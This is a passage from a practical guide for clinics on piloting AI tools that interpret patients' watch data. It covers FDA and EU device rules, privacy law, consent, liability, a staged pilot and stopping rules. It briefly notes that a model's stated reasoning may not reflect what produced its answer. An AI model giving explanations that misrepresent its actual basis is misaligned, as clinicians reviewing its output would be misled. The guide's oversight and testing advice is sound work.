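Twenty-eight daily resting heart rates are repeated measurements, so on a literal reading they are a pattern. The heart failure example suggests they are not. FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets every condition it isn't said to fail, and this one fails only the third and fourth. FDA therefore seems to accept one heart rate a day as medical information, although it also describes a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling.

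A tool that reads one resting heart rate per day and lists questions for the clinician has a fair case for the exemption, but a tool that reads heart rate every hour or minute has a poor one. A code-running agent that computes the daily averages itself probably has a poor case too, because it processes the minute-by-minute readings even if the clinician sees only 28 daily averages. Developers therefore face a trade-off, since finer data and running code improve the answers but also make the product more likely to count as a device.

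FDA accepts that activity monitors sold only for fitness are not medical devices, so a maker could argue that a fitness watch has no medical purpose and its readings don't come from a signal acquisition system. But FDA treats ordinary photographs as medical images once software analyzes them for a medical purpose, and it could reason the same way about heart rates.

### Whether a clinician can review the basis

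For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended users and patients, the data the software needs and their required quality, and how the developers built and tested it. The output should identify missing or unexpected values. In the lung disease example, that includes the number of days without step data and any high day-to-day variability. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician has no time to review anything.

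Asked about large language models at the March briefing, FDA staff said that software using one may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but they did not explain how. The model's stated reasoning is a poor basis for that review, because it may not be what produced the answer. A clinician can check dated observations against the table but not interpretations, so the condition should be easier to meet for a product that gives only observations and a list of gaps.

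Treatment suggestions face stricter requirements. One example in the guidance is a program that uses a database of clinical studies to rank depression treatments for a patient. FDA considers it a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, even though the decision isn't urgent and the program shows the clinician which parts of the record it used. A chatbot that recommends a treatment based on its general training would presumably be considered a device for the same reason.

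### What the January 2026 revisions changed

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had said that version added conditions not clearly grounded in the statute. The four statutory conditions did not change.

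The statement that a single measurement is not a pattern is new. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls it more a clarification than a real change, since the 2022 version already described the continuum. A vendor who claims that the revision exempted all wearable data from regulation is wrong.

The more substantial change is that FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for some software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but it qualifies if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets every other condition. Software that gives a single risk score can qualify, but not if it reads hourly heart rates, because it then also fails the first condition.

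FDA also now considers urgency only under the fourth condition, instead of the third. It now recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available, to avoid overloading the clinician. MIND's short statements, with the charts one click away, fit that advice well.

### Why a wellness watch doesn't settle the matter

The watch itself often falls under a separate FDA policy. The agency does not check whether low-risk "general wellness" products comply with the device rules, and its other January revision clarified that wearables with optical sensors can qualify. Roberts and Deoras (2026), in *Refresh on General Wellness*, give the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. It qualifies if its maker has validated the values, but not if the maker's claims imply clinical use.

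A wellness watch is allowed to suggest seeing a professional. In a briefing on the policy, FDA staff offered the wording "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days". The notification is not allowed to name tachycardia (an abnormally fast heart rate) or mention its usual threshold of 100 beats per minute.

Patients are free to share such data with a clinician, but the watch's legal status is weak evidence of its accuracy. The FDA sets no specific validation requirements, so the manufacturer's own tests can be enough. The agency encourages manufacturers to publish their results but does not require it. A clinic still needs independent error figures for the watch model its patients wear.

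The wellness status also doesn't extend to software that interprets the data for a psychiatrist, because a wellness product may not be intended to diagnose or manage a disease. The status of chatbots that give consumers wellness advice is less clear, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists them among the technologies that lack regulatory clarity.

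More rules are likely. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It creates no new requirements, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency aims to issue formal guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of submissions. A clinic that signs a multiyear contract should ask what the vendor will do if its product becomes a regulated device.

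### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, which excludes general-purpose and lifestyle software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, the second of four risk levels, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body has to assess the product before it goes on sale.

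A product that helps psychiatrists use a month of heart rates to judge whether a treatment is working would be a medical device in class IIa or above, whether it reads one value a day or one a minute. The clinic should ask for the product's certificate and check that its stated purpose covers how staff want to use it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need this independent assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions the time a clinician needs to open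 the table, though "support" could reasonably include it.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device rules already apply, so the delay does not excuse a vendor's missing certificate. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to how the device rules classify software, and a clinic should check the status of that proposal.

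Using a general chatbot does not fully avoid the AI Act. An organization that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can take on the maker's duties. This could happen to a hospital that officially adopts a general chatbot to diagnose depression from watch data.

### Who holds the data

Several organizations handle a patient's self-tracking data, and the main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers only some of them. It applies to health insurers, most providers, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. It generally doesn't apply to a watch manufacturer or an app that a patient chose independently.

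| Where the data are | Does HIPAA apply? | What the clinic should know |
|---|---|---|
| With the watch's maker | Usually not | The maker's terms, consumer protection law and state privacy laws apply |
| In the patient's own chatbot account | Usually not | The patient decides what to upload and may not know the terms |
| In the clinic's records | Yes, for most clinics | A provider that never bills or sends similar transactions electronically may be exempt |
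| With an AI company working for the clinic | Yes | The clinic needs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the company to HIPAA's rules |
| In a clinician's personal chatbot account | The clinic's duties still apply | There is usually no such agreement, so pasting patient data there is probably a violation |

Deleting the patient's name doesn't solve the problem in the last row. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that HIPAA recognizes two ways to de-identify data. One is a determination by an expert. The other, Safe Harbor, requires removing a fixed list of identifiers, including every date more specific than the year, so a table with a row for 10 May doesn't qualify. Numbering the days from 1 to 28 removes the dates, but the model can then no longer tell weekends from working days, and an unusual pattern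 of behaviour might still identify someone.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires special protection for health data whoever holds them, including the maker of the patient's watch. A clinic needs a legal basis for using the data and a contract with any company that processes them, and it will usually have to assess the privacy risks before it starts.

The contract with an outside host should cover security, data use, and changes to the model or its terms of use. Using Legal 500's checklist for investors, a clinic can ask whether the provider keeps submitted data and for how long, whether it trains its models on that data, and whether it can withdraw the model or restrict its use in health care. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the clinic's test results will also be out of date.

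### Consent and shared control

Agreeing to therapy doesn't mean a patient knows that a company in another state will receive their sleep data, so the clinic should explain which measurements it wants, for what period, who will see them, which company will process them and when everyone will delete them. A patient should be able to refuse or withdraw without losing care. Data on calls and nearby Bluetooth devices also reveal something about other people, who haven't consented, which is a reason to leave these data out unless the patient's problem requires them.

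A patient who shares watch data may assume that someone is monitoring them, so the most important sentence in the consent form is probably one about what the clinic will not do. If staff look at the data only before appointments, the form should state this plainly and tell the patient whom to call in a crisis.

Under one proposal, patients own the data, and both they and their clinicians can query it. Patients could then correct a wrong assumption before an appointment and take the records along when changing therapists. They could easily cut off access if the data stayed in an account they control, although anything the clinic had already copied into its notes would remain there.

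Ownership doesn't determine who can see the questions that clinicians and patients ask. A patient might be hurt to find "Is she relapsing?" in a shared history, or might not want the therapist to see a question they asked at 3 am about their sleep. It seems best to share the data and keep each person's queries private by default. US law also treats the two users differently, because its exemption from medical device regulation covers only recommendations to professionals. A vendor that adds a patient login to an exempt product may make part of it a medical device.

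### Who answers for an error

A clinician who acts on a model's explanation is responsible for that decision, much as they would be after relying on a mistaken textbook. The clinic may be liable for choosing an unsuitable tool or leaving staff no time to check it, and the vendor may be liable for a defective product or false claims about it. How a court would divide liability depends on the country, the contract and the facts. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software.

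Vendors often try to shift responsibility to the clinic through their terms, for example by requiring a clinician to verify every output. If checking every output takes longer than an appointment allows, a clinic that agrees to those terms has accepted a duty it can't perform. The clinic should ask its malpractice insurer in writing whether the policy covers the intended use.

If an explanation influenced a session or a decision, the record should let someone reconstruct how. It should include:

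- the product, the model version if known, and the date;
- the period and columns of data, with the number of missing days;
- the prompts and the full output, stored apart from the clinical notes with a label such as "unverified";
- the claims the clinician checked, and the result;
- what the patient said about them;
- the decision, and the evidence for it other than the model's output.

The clinical note itself can be short. This one is invented:

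> I reviewed 28 days of watch data, from 14 February to 13 March, with two nights missing. The software listed three nights with under five hours of sleep, starting on 8 March, and I checked these against the table. The patient says her son was ill that week. I made no change to her treatment.

The note keeps the device's reading separate from the patient's account and leaves out the explanations that nobody confirmed.

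### Which uses to allow

FDA's discussion paper suggests ranking uses by how independently the software directs or takes action and by how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The ranking below applies both criteria to self-tracking data, from the lowest risk to the highest. The rules in the last column are suggestions for a first pilot.

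| Use | If the output is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient about a dated observation | The patient can usually correct it | Allow, after checking the value |
| Choose what the patient tracks next | Some wasted effort | Allow |
| Draft a summary for the record | Colleagues may repeat the error | Allow only if someone checks every number and removes unsupported causes |
| Judge whether a therapy is working | A useless treatment continues, or a useful one stops | Allow only as a supplement to an interview and a questionnaire |
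| Decide how soon to see a patient | Someone ill has to wait | Do not allow |
| Watch for a crisis between appointments | A patient in danger gets no help | Do not allow |
| Start, stop or change a medication | Side effects, withdrawal or relapse | Do not allow |

The order of the last two uses could reasonably be reversed, since a missed crisis can be fatal. Neither belongs in a pilot that relies on data so weakly related to a person's state of mind.

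Self-tracking data can still inform medication decisions even if the model is banned from them. A psychiatrist may ask a patient about three nights of short sleep, hear that the patient has been restless since a dose increase, and lower the dose. That decision depends on the patient's account and the psychiatrist's examination. If the psychiatrist instead lowered the dose because the model described the short nights as a side effect, the decision would depend on the model's interpretation.

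One conversation can cover every row of the table. A clinician might ask what changed in March, then whether the change looks like a relapse, then what dose other doctors would use. The FDA raises the same concern about systems that become more directive as a conversation goes on. The rules therefore have to apply to each question, not just to the user's original reason for opening the program.

### A pilot in stages

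National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists ways the FDA thinks developers could test a product: run it on past patient data, operate it without letting the output affect care, have clinicians review the output, or conduct a clinical study. A clinic can follow roughly the same order on a smaller scale.

A clinic begins by writing down the permitted uses, the people who may use the tool and the exact opening prompt. Someone then collects past cases, perhaps 30 patients' tables with the identifying details removed. These should include an uneventful month, a month with many gaps, a night worker and someone who changed watches. A collection of only striking cases would hide any tendency the tool has to find problems in everything. If the tool explains each of the 30 tables and answers four follow-up questions about each, the clinic gets 150 responses.

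Staff grade the numbers and the interpretations separately, because a single score would let good arithmetic hide bad inference. Checking the numbers only requires comparing the averages, counts and extremes with the spreadsheet. For the interpretations, two clinicians independently mark any cause, feeling or disorder that the data don't support, then compare their marks. They will disagree fairly often, as the raters did in the audit by Zhu and colleagues. These disagreements are worth discussing because they show where the clinic hasn't decided what counts as support.

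The planted-error test comes next and measures the staff as well as the tool. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. Staff who catch all ten might still miss up to about a quarter of such errors in the long run, but catching only four is reason enough to stop and change the procedure.

In the next stage, the tool runs on current patients without affecting their care. Clinicians look at the plots and hold their sessions as usual. Afterwards they read the model's explanation and note whether it contained anything true and useful that they had missed. This is the clinic's best chance to find out whether the model adds anything to the plots. If it rarely does, the clinic can stop there and use only the plots.

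A few volunteers start using it in sessions only after that. They should time the whole process, including exporting the data, preparing the table and checking the claims, and compare that with the time the plots alone would take, rather than rely on their impression of the time saved. If the process takes 12 minutes per patient, a therapist who uses it for ten patients a week spends two hours a week on it.

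Patients should have a say too, preferably through someone other than their own therapist, whom they may not want to disappoint. That person can ask whether the observations matched what they remembered, whether they felt understood or watched, and whether they wore the watch differently because someone would look at the data. The clinic should also ask patients who declined to take part, because otherwise it will hear only from people who liked the idea.

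### What 150 error-free responses would show

Suppose all 150 responses from the past cases contain only correct numbers. The error rate may still be above zero, because a tool that makes rare mistakes can get through 150 responses by luck. If the chance of a response with an error is *p* and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing none in 150 is:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰

Setting (1 − *p*)^150, the chance of no errors in 150 trials, equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or 1.98%. If the true error rate were any higher, 150 trials without an error would happen less than one time in twenty. The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error, which here is 3/150, or 2%.

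The clinic would need about 300 error-free responses to support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. Even at an error rate of 2% per response, almost one in ten five-response sessions will contain at least one error.

The calculation depends on some assumptions that a small pilot can easily break:

- The 150 responses come from only 30 tables, and a table that confuses the model once may do so again. If results within a table have a correlation of 0.2, the 150 responses are worth about 83 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 3.6%.
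- The graders have to notice the errors. If the planted-error test shows that they catch 80% of wrong numbers, the limit rises from 2% to about 2.5%, even with independent responses.
- The clinic must choose the 150 responses in advance. If it simply keeps going until it gets 150 correct ones in a row, even a tool with a 2% error rate will eventually pass.
- The result applies to one model, one prompt and similar tables. After a model update, the clinic has to run the test again.

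Requiring a perfect score would also reject many good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of producing 150 responses without an error. The clinic might decide beforehand to accept one error, which would make the upper limit on the true error rate about 3.1% if the responses are independent. The 2023 version of GPT-4 would have failed either test almost immediately.

The clinic can't use the same rule to certify interpretations, because the rule needs a clear definition of an error, and two careful clinicians may disagree on whether "a disrupted routine" goes beyond the data. The clinic can instead report how many responses each grader marked and how often the graders agreed.

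### When to stop

The clinic should write the stopping rule before the first session. By the third month, staff will have spent time on the tool and someone will have recommended it to colleagues, so each bad result will be easier to explain away. The figures here are examples, and a clinic can choose stricter ones.

| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| Patient data go to an account without a suitable contract | Stops that day and follows its procedure for data breaches |
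| Someone delays urgent care or changes a medication because of the output | Stops that day and reviews the case |
| The provider changes the model | Pauses until the past cases pass again |
| Two wrong numbers reach patients within a month | Pauses and finds out why the check missed them |
| Staff catch fewer than eight of ten planted errors | Pauses, changes the procedure and repeats the test with new errors |
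| After eight weeks, preparation and checking still take more than ten minutes per patient | Ends the pilot, or limits the tool to cases where the time seems worthwhile |
| Fewer than one session in five yields a true and useful observation that the plots had not already suggested | Ends the pilot |

One person who didn't choose the product should have the authority to apply these rules without asking the vendor or the pilot's sponsor.
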